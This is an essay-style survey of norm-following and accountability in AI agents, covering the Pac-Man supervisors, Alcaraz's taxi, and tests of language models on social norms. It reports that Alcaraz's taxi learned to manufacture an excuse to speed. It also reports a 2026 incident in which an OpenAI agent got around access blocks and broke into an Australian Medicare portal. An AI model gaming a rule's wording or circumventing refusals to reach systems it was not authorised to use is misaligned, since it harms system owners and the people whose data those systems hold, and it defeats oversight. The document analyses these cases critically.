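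4. The agent makes whichever remaining move has the highest expected score.

Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so "eat a ghost" has to be translated into these moves. The supervisor does this with constitutive rules, under which going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one cell of the square to the north. Because the ghost's next move is unknown, the rule is deliberately cautious and forbids some moves that would have been harmless.

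Sometimes every available move breaks a norm, for instance when scared ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor. The supervisor then chooses what Neufeld and colleagues call the lesser evil. It scores each move as the number of norms complied with minus the number violated, and selects the move with the highest score. This treats all norms as equally important, so a warehouse robot using the same rule would injure one person rather than block an exit and damage a shelf.

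These tests measure misapplication, that is, whether the rules about moves capture the norm about eating. They don't measure whether an agent recognises a norm, because the norm is simple and the supervisor always has it. The agent also can't act against the supervisor's verdict while a permitted move remains. Capturing the norm is harder than it looks. In a "vegetarian" version, where Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one, Neufeld and colleagues achieved full compliance only after adding norms they found by studying the supervisor's log of events. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) compared the supervisor with another way of encoding the norms, using an agent trained on 250 games and evaluated on 1,000. Its encoding also forbids Pac-Man to stop where a ghost could run into him, but he might still eat one.

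If the norms are kept outside the learned behaviour, the developer can change them by editing the supervisor's list, whereas an agent that learned them through its rewards might need retraining from scratch. However, Alcaraz objects that an agent supervised in this way may choose a permitted move that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, Pac-Man is allowed to enter a corridor in which he will have to eat a ghost. The agent can't foresee the violation from its estimates, because they predict only points.

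### Learning to expect violations

Alcaraz's own design trains the agent to predict violations as well as rewards. He calls it π-NoCCHIO because he compares a learner that pursues only reward to Pinocchio and the component that judges it to Jiminy Cricket. He illustrates the design with a driverless taxi that has stopped on a city road beside a nearly empty car park.

The judging component contains a model of each stakeholder, here the taxi company and the police. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which normally creates an exception. The police model supplies the counterargument that a parking space is nearby, which defeats the exception. Nothing defeats the police argument, so the norm applies, and the component sends the taxi a violation signal alongside its ordinary reward. Without a nearby parking space, the exception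 would have held and there would have been no violation.

Over many trials, the taxi learns two estimates for each action, the reward it can expect and the number of violations it can expect. Alcaraz gives these values for a moment when a customer is waiting nearby and the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
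| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 and at 50. It then chooses driving at 50 because the reward is higher. It would not accept more expected violations for any reward, however large. Alcaraz also offers a more relaxed variant in which the designer sets a tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, all four actions would pass the first test, and the taxi would stop on the road.

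He tested both variants in a simulated town, a ten-by-ten grid, using 2,000,000 training steps. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping unlawfully on the road.

| Version of the town | What Alcaraz changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing; every step costs points | The taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 |
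| B | No cost for time while the taxi is empty, and a bonus for collecting a passenger | The taxi scored the maximum of 140.5 with no violations |
| C | The ban on speeding sometimes applies even when the taxi has an excuse | The taxi complied with the altered norm |
| D | A pavement square offers a shortcut | The taxi with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut; the strict taxi did not |

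The taxi lost two points in town A because it couldn't tell exactly when morning would end, which affected whether it could lawfully stop. These tests compared two variants of the same design, so they don't show that the design does better than a supervisor like the one for Pac-Man. They also gave the judging component a correct description of every situation. In a real street, a camera might fail to detect the parking space, and the component would then misapply the norm however well the taxi had learned. The tests therefore measure only whether a learner acts against norms that have already been recognised and applied for it.

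The taxi got a perfect score in town B, but it had learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, lateness excuses speeding, and driving fast loses fewer points. The taxi created its own excuse to speed without breaking a rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Counting violations would not reveal it, because the taxi had the norm, applied it correctly and complied with it, so none of the three failures occurred.

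One objection is that the designers should have written the exception more carefully. Alcaraz considers this unrealistic because designers have often overlooked flaws in computer systems. The objection has some merit here, since the flaw is in the exception and a person who wanted to drive fast could exploit it too. But a program that tries millions of actions to get a higher score is much more likely to find such flaws than a person driving to work.

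### Penalties or strict priority

Alcaraz argues against the simpler method of subtracting points for each violation. If rewards have no upper limit, an agent may find one large enough to make a violation worthwhile. A purchasing agent that loses 50 points for a late payment will pay late whenever the delay earns it more than 50.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, identify the opposite problem with strict priority. In a risky environment, almost anything an agent does may slightly increase the chance of violating its most important norm. An agent that ranks this norm above all else will then ignore its other norms and its task. Suppose the purchasing agent's first priority is never to reveal the company's prices. Each order it sends carries a tiny risk that someone will intercept it, so a strict agent would stop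 buying parts.

Instead of using a tolerance margin as Alcaraz does, Neufeld and colleagues return to penalties, but search for penalty sizes that produce acceptable conduct overall. The more important norm generally takes priority, but a large improvement in keeping the less important one can outweigh a slight decline in keeping it. They attach each penalty to a precise description of a violation, including violations that depend on time, such as missing a deadline.

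Penalising violations avoids a problem that Neufeld and others found with rewarding compliance. An agent counts as complying with a norm even when the norm doesn't apply to it, so a learner that earns points for compliance may prolong its task to collect more. For example, a purchasing agent that earned a point for every day without an overdue bill would have a reason to drag out its negotiations.

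The new method works with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates what to do. Earlier methods typically stored a separate value for every combination of situation and action, which is impossible in a large environment. The researchers tested the new method in a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and report improved performance overall. Someone still has to choose between penalties and strict priority, and that choice is a value judgment about how much extra risk of a serious violation is acceptable in return for better conduct elsewhere.

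Learning methods also differ in which norms they can handle. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) notes that existing techniques for teaching norms to learning agents can handle only some normative systems, and aims to improve the techniques that use the supervisor. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated, are a known difficulty, because a method that treats a violation as the worst outcome gives the agent no guidance on what to do afterward.

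### Language models given norms in words

All of these agents need someone to translate the norms into logic, priorities or numbers. A language model can read "pay within thirty days of delivery" as written. It takes the written norms and a description of the situation as input and produces a message or an action. Developers can inspect the rule that BOID or the Pac-Man supervisor uses to get from input to output, but a language model has no such separate rule. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that broke a norm overlooked it, misread it or disregarded it.

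Experiments on recognition are the easiest to run, because researchers only have to ask the model questions. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models that can process text and images on five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to elderly people. They produced six short stories for each norm. In two, a character follows the norm and is either praised or gets no reaction. In three, a character breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, someone scolds the offender and also punishes the bystanders who did nothing. The researchers also turned all 30 stories into four-panel comic strips.

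The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was, whether anyone had broken it, and whether anyone had punished the bystanders. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and outside evaluators checked the stories for two of the norms.

| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
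| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

The models were best at detecting violations, with a median accuracy of 95.8%. The median was 90.6% for stories in which the character kept the norm and 75% for those in which someone punished the bystanders. The last kind involves a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. To answer correctly, a model has to work out who broke the original norm, who punished the offender, and who stood by.

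These scores overstate how well the models did, because "no" is the right answer to most of the yes-or-no questions. Judging by the design of the stories, a model that identified the norm and the person it applied to, then answered "no" to everything else, would score about 77%. Llama 4 Maverick did no better than that on images. Ambiguous images explain some of the errors, since some comic strips could suggest a different norm, such as politeness. But the outside evaluators agreed with the researchers on 95.83% of the answers about images, well above the models' average. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

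The experiment measures whether a model recognizes a norm and, when the model has to judge whether a character broke it, whether it applies the norm correctly, but it doesn't measure conduct. A model that knows the woman in the story should have knocked may still open the door without knocking when it controls a robot. The experiment also omits permissions, and its norms have no competing exceptions or deadlines. A model could pass it easily and still be unable to tell whether a court order excuses a seller from its duty of secrecy.

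Chowdhury and colleagues cite work in which Haque and Singh used ChatGPT to extract commitments, obligations and prohibitions from written contracts. ChatGPT sometimes hallucinated, and it lost some of the norms' nuance. An agent relying on the extracted norms could obey one that the contract doesn't contain.

### Checks and memory outside the model

Some researchers want to surround the language model with components that check what it does. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose agents that write and test software alongside people. A component called the normative reasoner would check for violations at three points:

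- **Goals:** if a goal would require the agent to store users' data in breach of a privacy norm, the agent rejects or revises the goal.
- **Plans:** if one plan for a login system writes secret access keys into the code, the agent discards it and selects a plan that complies.
- **Actions:** if a badly configured tool records users' internet addresses, a monitor detects the breach and the agent removes the data.

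The check on actions matters because an agent that chooses a lawful plan can still break a norm by accident. The design combines a filter like the one in Pac-Man with a response to violations the filter misses.

The agents would also translate informal remarks into commitments. In one example, a team leader says "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", meaning that she will check some proposed code. The agent records that she owes it a review within 24 hours if it submits the code, which is slightly different from what she said. If she spoke on Monday morning and the agent submitted the code on Tuesday evening, the deadline she stated seems to have passed already, but the recorded commitment may give her until Wednesday evening. An agent that follows its record perfectly might therefore misjudge whether she kept her promise. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual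 agents but not yet tested how well a team keeps its norms.

An agent also has to retain a promise until it is time to keep it. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that language models don't by themselves guarantee that commitments persist. They recommend storing commitments, norms and relationships outside the model and giving the model an up-to-date selection of them before each decision. The purchasing agent would then see its unpaid invoices before placing a new order, even if it had accepted the goods weeks earlier in a different conversation.

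This remedy targets failures of recognition. The model can't take the invoice into account if the selection omits it, but even when the invoice is included, the model may still decide to spend the money on frames. Gürcan and Challenger make a conceptual argument and report no experiment, so they leave open how often each failure would occur.

A test of promise-keeping would have to distinguish agents that forget a promise or mistake its terms from agents that knowingly break it. Researchers could let one agent promise another to pay on day 30, then offer it a profitable use for the money on day 29. They would record what the agent did and ask it what it owed and when. An agent that had forgotten the promise would need better memory, and one that gave the wrong date would need a better record of the terms. An agent that described the debt correctly and spent the money anyway would have acted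 against a norm it recognised. Comparing runs with and without the offer would show whether the offer led the agent to break its promise.

A safety test that recorded only whether a model stayed within its authorised scope would not show whether a model that failed had misunderstood the limits or knowingly exceeded them.

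## Who answers when an agent breaks a norm

If the bicycle company's agent knows that 1,200 dollars are due for saddles but spends the money on frames, the seller can prove the breach from the payment record, but the record doesn't establish who has to explain it. According to Chopra and Singh, the right to demand an explanation comes from a norm, which gives one party, the account-taker, standing to expect certain behaviour from another, the account-giver. The seller can demand an explanation because the buyer owed it payment, but a rival firm that only hears about the unpaid bill cannot.

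Chopra and Singh connect accountability with autonomy, which they take to include the ability to act unexpectedly and violate a norm. Some violations are selfish, while others, like the researcher's warning about the algae bloom, are justified. A system that leaves its members free to break norms therefore needs a way to find out afterwards which kind of violation occurred. The account-giver's explanation may excuse the violation, and it may also persuade the stakeholders to change the norm.

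### Traceability, penalties and the nurse

Some computer scientists use "accountability" to mean traceability, the ability to work out afterwards who did what. Chopra and Singh consider traceability useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient whose records leak can hold the hospital accountable even if the attacker left no trace. If Alice gets Bob to do something she must not do, a perfect log would contain Bob's name, but Alice would still have to answer for the norm she violated.

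In the hospital example, the hospital owes an explanation but may not be able to give a good one. Without records, it can say only that it doesn't know what happened, and the patient can't check whether that is true. The patient must also find out about the leak before asking. So accountability can exist without traceability, but it may then achieve little.

Chopra and Singh disagree with those who treat accountability as the penalty a party incurs when it fails to act as expected. In their example, a nurse named Don must not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and he risks losing his bonus if he does. They argue that this penalty changes the norm into "don't give the drug, but if you do, pay", so that once Don has paid, he no longer owes anyone an explanation.

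Suppose Charlie is flat-lining and Don gives him the drug. Don may know that nobody will punish him, which makes his expected penalty zero, but he is still accountable for what he did. If Charlie survives, people may even praise Don. Chopra and Singh conclude that sanctions and rewards follow accountability and don't belong in its definition.

The emergency case is convincing because, if accountability were just the expected penalty, Don would have none when the hospital has every reason to ask what happened. The claim that a penalty removes the duty to explain is weaker, because it depends on the rules. A driver who pays a parking fine is usually not asked to explain, but a hospital can both take away Don's bonus and require a written report by the end of his shift. Formally, these are two separate obligations that take effect when he violates the prohibition. The penalty replaces the explanation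 only if the rule-makers offer it as an alternative.

The argument does apply to an agent that decides whether to comply by comparing its gain from a violation with the expected fine. Raising the fine may make such an agent comply more often but will never make it explain itself, so its designer has to add that duty separately.

Don could refuse to write the report, so a penalty may also be needed to enforce the duty to explain. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how other disciplines handle this. Among the writers it discusses, Lindberg includes in every accountability relationship a right to sanction those who fail to justify their decisions, and Fox calls accountability "soft" if the account-taker can demand answers but can't impose sanctions or compensation. Chopra and Singh's definition covers Don even when nobody would punish him, but it doesn't guarantee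 that the hospital can make him answer.

### Agents as representatives

Don can explain himself and has a bonus to lose, whereas a purchasing program may be able to produce an explanation but has no money of its own to compensate a seller. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues argue that the regulations of a virtual marketplace apply to the people behind the software agents. In commerce, they say, agents merely represent people, however intelligent the agents are, and it is the people who bear the consequences of obeying or disobeying the regulations.

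They compare the situation to that of a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. If the filing breaks the regulations, the owner answers for it, unless the accountant has violated the regulations of the accounting profession. A purchasing program has no professional duties of its own, so any comparable duties would have to fall on its developer. If the program paid late because the developer had miscounted the days, the bicycle company would answer to the seller, who would not need to know who wrote the program, and the developer would answer to the company.

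Deciding who answers for an agent is simplest when it has one identifiable principal. Suppose an employee instructs a company's purchasing agent, the company has set the agent's spending limits, and a software vendor changes the agent's behaviour in an overnight update. All three have influenced the order the agent places the next morning. The marketplace can still hold the company to account, but only because its rules make the company answerable as the registered buyer. Similar rules have to settle who answers when a buyer delegates its commitment to a bank.

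Norms can also apply to the agents themselves. Noriega and colleagues contrast commerce with an imagined virtual world in which each agent acts on its own behalf and is subject to that world's regulations. If one agent stole another's virtual sword, the operator could return the sword and suspend the thief, and nobody outside that world would have lost anything. But if people could sell such swords for real money, the theft might cost someone a month's income. Suspending the thief wouldn't repay that person, who would need someone outside the virtual world to answer for the loss.

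### The responsibility gap

Treating agents as representatives assumes that principals can fairly be made to answer for them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its developers and users may be unable to foresee or control a particular act even if they take every reasonable precaution.
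3. The machine is not a being that anyone can fairly blame or punish.
4. So for some harmful acts, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, its commander gave no order to kill prisoners, and punishing a weapon makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths like these.

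Better engineering doesn't obviously remove the problem. Developers often use learning because they can't specify the right behaviour in advance, and this also makes the behaviour hard to predict. Chopra and Singh accept that it is hard to predict what a learning agent will learn and how it will then act.

They can reply that accountability doesn't require foresight or blame. In their example of a lender whose program makes questionable loan decisions, the lender has to answer to a regulator even though the regulator finds that the lender did nothing wrong. This kind of accountability ensures that somebody has to investigate and explain. But Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the kind of responsibility that makes blame fair, and an explanation from a blameless lender doesn't make anyone responsible in that sense.

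Another reply is that the blame lies with an earlier decision. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't foresee which child it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite one. Likewise, a company may not be able to predict which website its agent will break into, but may have good evidence that its agents sometimes do this. This reply covers many real cases, and will cover more as companies learn from past incidents. It doesn't cover a developer who tested an agent thoroughly, restricted its access and saw no sign of danger.

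Lawmakers can also make a company pay for harm regardless of fault, as many legal systems do for defective products. Victims then receive compensation, and companies have a reason to be careful. This fills a gap in liability, but paying compensation doesn't make a careful company guilty.

The problem starts with describing software agents as autonomous. *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* regards that description as morally problematic because of what it implies for responsibility and liability. It also suggests that anticipating how the law will handle failures could influence how people design these systems. If so, developers partly control the size of the responsibility gap. They can require a person to approve risky actions, for instance, and a developer who could reasonably include such a safeguard but doesn't is responsible for leaving it out.

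These replies leave a gap in blame only for harms that reasonable care would not have prevented. People already accept that nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained car's brakes fail. A defender of the gap argument could answer that brake failure looks like an accident, while a break-in by an agent looks like a wrong, and victims of a wrong reasonably expect to find a wrongdoer. That answer is strongest if the agent can do wrong, but the argument's third premise makes this hard to maintain.

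### Designing agents that can give an account

Even when the principal has to answer, it may depend on the agent for the facts. Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability themselves, both by explaining their own conduct and by questioning others. They argue that the ability to reason about norms and commitments is only part of what this requires. Such an agent knows what it owed, but it must also know what to record and how to answer questions. They describe what is needed at each step:

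1. **Planning:** before starting a task, the agent takes into account that someone may later ask about it. It might choose a plan that includes keeping a log or that follows recognised best practice.
2. **Recording:** the agent keeps a trace of its work, which covers the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, the one it took and why, and the result.
3. **Deciding whether to ask:** the account-taker compares the result with an acceptable standard, not with the best possible result. A passenger whose taxi driver estimated 20 to 30 minutes has no complaint about a trip of 25. The account-taker also weighs the cost of an inquiry against its likely benefits.
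4. **Giving the account:** the agent selects and summarises the parts of the trace that bear on the question, since a person is unlikely to have time to analyse all of it.
5. **Debating it:** the account-taker asks why the agent acted as it did and what it would have done under different rules or with different information.
6. **Judging and repairing:** the account-taker decides whether the agent is liable and chooses any remedies. These include putting the service right, compensating victims, imposing a sanction, and preventing a repeat.

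Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an imagined earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an uncharted hazard on its new route and arrives hours late, after the condition of the wounded has worsened. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its norms allow such a request only if its latest map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the urgently needed supplies.

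The robot has kept the norm, so a check for violations would find nothing to correct. The operator finds the fault in the norm by questioning the robot. The operator also orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often, and several drones stop working a few days later. A supervisor questions the operator, learns that the operator did not consult a technician, and introduces a norm that requires this consultation in future.

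The example is fictional, and Cranefield and Oren report no experiment. They leave open how an agent should decide which facts are relevant before it knows what anyone will ask. They also warn that each inquiry can add another layer of procedure, as happens in universities, and say that remedies should target the agents that need them. As with Moor's test, a persuasive justification may be inaccurate, so the account-taker needs to check it against a trace recorded at the time.

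Baldoni and colleagues, whose work Cranefield and Oren discuss, add a rule for when an agent accepts a goal. The agent may state what resources it needs. If it accepts an impossible goal without asking for enough, it has to answer for having declared the goal possible. Applying this rule to a company that accepts work on its agent's behalf would weaken the excuse that the company couldn't have known the goal was impossible.

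### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal.

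The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

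On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that both houses of parliament had appointed the committee in August to examine the risks of AI and whether existing laws are adequate. That mandate gave it standing to question OpenAI on the public's behalf.

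The committee's questions concerned two norms. One forbids entering parts of a computer system without authorisation. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon accepted that the breach "should not have happened". The other requires a company that discovers such a breach to tell the affected party promptly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion. So the committee held OpenAI to an expectation that the company accepted but no reporting law imposed.

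Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. He agreed that neither reason was good enough. The responsibility gap has no bearing on this failure, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before they told anyone in Australia. It is more relevant to the break-in, which OpenAI says it did not intend. But a company that runs an agent without its usual safeguards can't easily claim to have taken every reasonable precaution.

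The agent carried out the break-in, and OpenAI's staff accounted for it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and had found a way around them. The blocks show that the agent was refused access, but not whether it recognised a prohibition and disregarded it or treated the refusal as a technical obstacle. To find out, an investigator would need a trace of the options the agent considered and its reasons for choosing among them.

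The case fits the view of agents as representatives, but it is an easy one because OpenAI had built the agent, was running it and had set its task, so nobody could dispute whose agent it was. If another company had rented the model from OpenAI and given it the same task, the committee would first have had to decide which company to question.

The breach also shows how much an account-taker can depend on the account-giver's records. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI also had to search its records for similar incidents, and by October it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on using AI models to go through about 50 petabytes of data.

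The government also had to explain its actions. Services Australia's security staff didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach for nine days. These details became public on 23 November, when the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of messages after a senator requested them.

OpenAI told the committee that it would now notify affected parties immediately, even with incomplete information, and that it was monitoring models in real time during training. Kwon said this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

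Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its own review. The government hasn't released the full review. One recommendation is for a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit only if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would place the blame on the missing precaution, as the reply about the aggressive dog does. Another recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, but Albanese said that companies would have to report them.

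In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. OpenAI therefore had to explain itself in public without facing a criminal penalty, which supports Chopra and Singh's distinction between having to explain one's conduct and being punished for it. But the government plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly.

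## When the norms are wrong, incomplete or in conflict

OpenAI's agent broke a norm that almost everyone accepts, but an agent that breaks no norm can be a harder case for the norm-based view. Suppose a health insurer's agent decides applications for cover, and the insurer's rules require it to refuse anyone who is already ill. The agent applies the rule accurately, keeps its commitments and explains each refusal to anyone entitled to ask. A woman with diabetes can't get cover from this insurer or any other, because they all have the same rule. If acting ethically means following the system's norms, this agent has acted ethically, and so has any agent that faithfully serves an unjust institution.

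Making agents better at following norms doesn't answer this objection. *NormGym* (2026) tests how well a newcomer agent can work out a community's hidden norm from what the other agents do and which acts they publicly punish. The content of the norms is deliberately arbitrary, so a high score is evidence that an agent can learn a rule, but not that the rule is worth keeping.

### Chopra and Singh's definition of an ethical system

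Chopra and Singh respond by judging the system as well as the agent. They define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, exactly when its outcomes at that time align with those values. Outcomes are what has happened in the system, so admirable rules don't make a system ethical if they lead to bad results. A system can also become unethical without any change in its rules, if its outcomes stop aligning with the values.

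V may be the system's own values or those of another system, which makes criticism from outside possible. Chopra and Singh give the example of a healthcare system that leaves people uninsured because of pre-existing conditions, which many people would call unethical. If these critics hold values that the system doesn't share, they need to change its values or bring other people into writing the rules. If the system shares their values but has badly designed norms, better rules might be enough to satisfy them.

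Chopra and Singh accept that, under the definition, two systems can each be ethical from their own point of view and unethical from the other's, and they don't say whose values should decide. If the insurers care most about low premiums for healthy customers, their system is ethical by their values and unethical by those of the woman with diabetes. By the same definition, a slave-holding society whose outcomes suited the slaveholders was ethical from their point of view.

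A defender can point out that Chopra and Singh also ask whether a system's designers made an adequate effort to identify and engage all potential stakeholders, which slaveholders plainly did not do. This is a good answer, but it relies on the judgment that everyone a system affects deserves a say, and that judgment doesn't come from a slave society's norms.

Chopra and Singh hold that whether an agent's actions are ethical depends on whether the system is ethical, but they don't explain how. If every act that complies with an unethical system's norms is unethical, then a program that sends out the insurer's appointment reminders acts unethically, which seems too harsh. If compliant acts remain ethical relative to the system, then refusing the woman was ethical in that sense, and the objection still applies.

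A more plausible position is that an agent acts badly when its act contributes to the outcomes that make the system unethical. On this view, the refusal is wrong but the reminders are not. But that verdict depends on the refusal's effects and on the values V, so the norms no longer determine whether the agent acted ethically. The reply therefore shifts the judgment to the system, and judging the agent still requires the same values.

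Chopra and Singh leave agents free to break norms, so an agent could break the rule and insure the woman, and the stakeholders might then change the rule. But an agent whose only standards are the insurer's norms would have no reason to break it.

### A lender that breaks no rule

Well-meant norms can also fail. Chopra and Singh adapt an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which a lender uses a program to decide mortgage applications. The program doesn't use race as a criterion, but it increasingly approves white applicants and rejects Black ones. An investigation finds that it is rejecting worthy Black applicants. A program can do this without data on race if it relies on something correlated with race, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. The regulator absolves the lender, which violated no fair-lending norm, had no idea this would happen and was not negligent.

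Checking for violations doesn't reveal the problem here, but comparing the outcomes with the value of fair lending does. This is an advantage of defining an ethical system by its outcomes. The comparison still needs a standard for which applicants are worthy, and the program's own score can't be that standard.

United States law already had a norm of this kind when Chopra and Singh published the example in 2018. Under disparate-impact liability, a practice that doesn't mention race can be unlawful discrimination because of its effects. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act relied on an "effects test" drawn from Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. So a real lender in this position might have broken a fair-lending norm.

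On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the test. The Bureau argued that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that these words don't cover effects. It also worried that liability for effects could push lenders into balancing applicants by race, which might be unconstitutional. Lenders still may not intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies for race. Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B* concludes that, under this Act, lenders no longer need to guard against unintentional discrimination that arises as their credit models change.

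The imaginary regulator revises norms to close a loophole, but the real one loosened them. Critics say this opens a loophole, while the bureau says it is the correct reading of the statute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to challenge the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A court can decide whether the bureau had the legal power to make the rule, but applying the definition of an ethical system can't settle whether the rule was an improvement, because the two sides would supply different values for V.

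### A ticket rule and its purpose

The lender in the example did not intend the result. An agent can also deliberately defeat a norm's purpose while obeying its wording, as Alcaraz's taxi did when it waited until evening to have an excuse to speed.

In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues describe an imaginary online ticket service called Easyrider. A railway company owns it, and software agents working for travel agencies buy tickets there and resell them to passengers. Passengers value flexibility, so one rule allows people to buy and return tickets until five minutes before departure.

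Suppose a travel agency's software agent buys forty seats on every popular train, sells as many as it can at a higher price and returns the rest ten minutes before departure. Each purchase and return complies with the rule, which is meant to give passengers flexibility. But the agency's practice takes that flexibility away, because passengers who try to book a day ahead find the train full, although it may leave half empty.

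Designers can't always prevent this by drafting more carefully. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) points out that designing norms is difficult when the language of a system's objective has no direct link to the language of its norms. Easyrider's objective is about what passengers can do, whereas its rule is about when someone may return a ticket. The paper also shows that synthesising a suitable norm from data on agents' past behaviour is NP-complete.

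A designer could store the purpose beside the rule and require the agent to respect both. The travel agency's agent would then have to predict how its purchases affect other passengers and decide how much inconvenience is too much. Chopra and Singh recommended norms partly to spare agents this sort of reasoning.

### An agent with two rulebooks

An agent that belongs to two institutions may face different norms in each. The American lending rules are a mild case. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* notes that the new rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, and that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act. A lender that uses one model for both mortgages and car loans therefore has to watch for disparate effects in its mortgage lending but, as far as these two federal laws go, not in its car lending. It can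 comply with both laws by following the stricter one everywhere. The laws would conflict only if reducing a disparity under one required treating applicants differently by race, which the other forbids.

In a real conflict, an agent has no such safe course. Suppose a firm's selling agent trades on the bicycle company's marketplace, which forbids sellers to reveal who bought what. The firm also belongs to a product-safety register, whose members must report the buyers of any dangerous part within a day. The firm discovers that a batch of brake cables can snap. If its agent reports the buyers, it breaks the marketplace's rule, and if it keeps quiet, it breaks the register's.

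An agent may take part in several systems, so Chopra and Singh ask whether its actions are ethical from the point of view of a particular system. Reporting the buyers is ethical from the register's point of view and unethical from the marketplace's. Both verdicts are correct by this method, but the agent must still either report the buyers or not.

When two of the marketplace's rules conflict, its operator can amend one or rank them. Here neither institution has authority over the other, and each might rank its own rule first. The firm's developer could supply a ranking, as *Springdrift* (2026) does for a language-model agent by placing moral requirements above legal ones and legal ones above professional ones. With that ranking, the agent would report the cables if it classified preventing injuries as a moral requirement, but neither rulebook contains the ranking or the classification.

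### Revising the norms

Chopra and Singh's main remedy is governance, which they divide into three activities. In design, the stakeholders ask whether the norms satisfy everyone's values. In enactment, they check whether the parties behaved as expected. In adaptation, they use what they have learned to change the norms.

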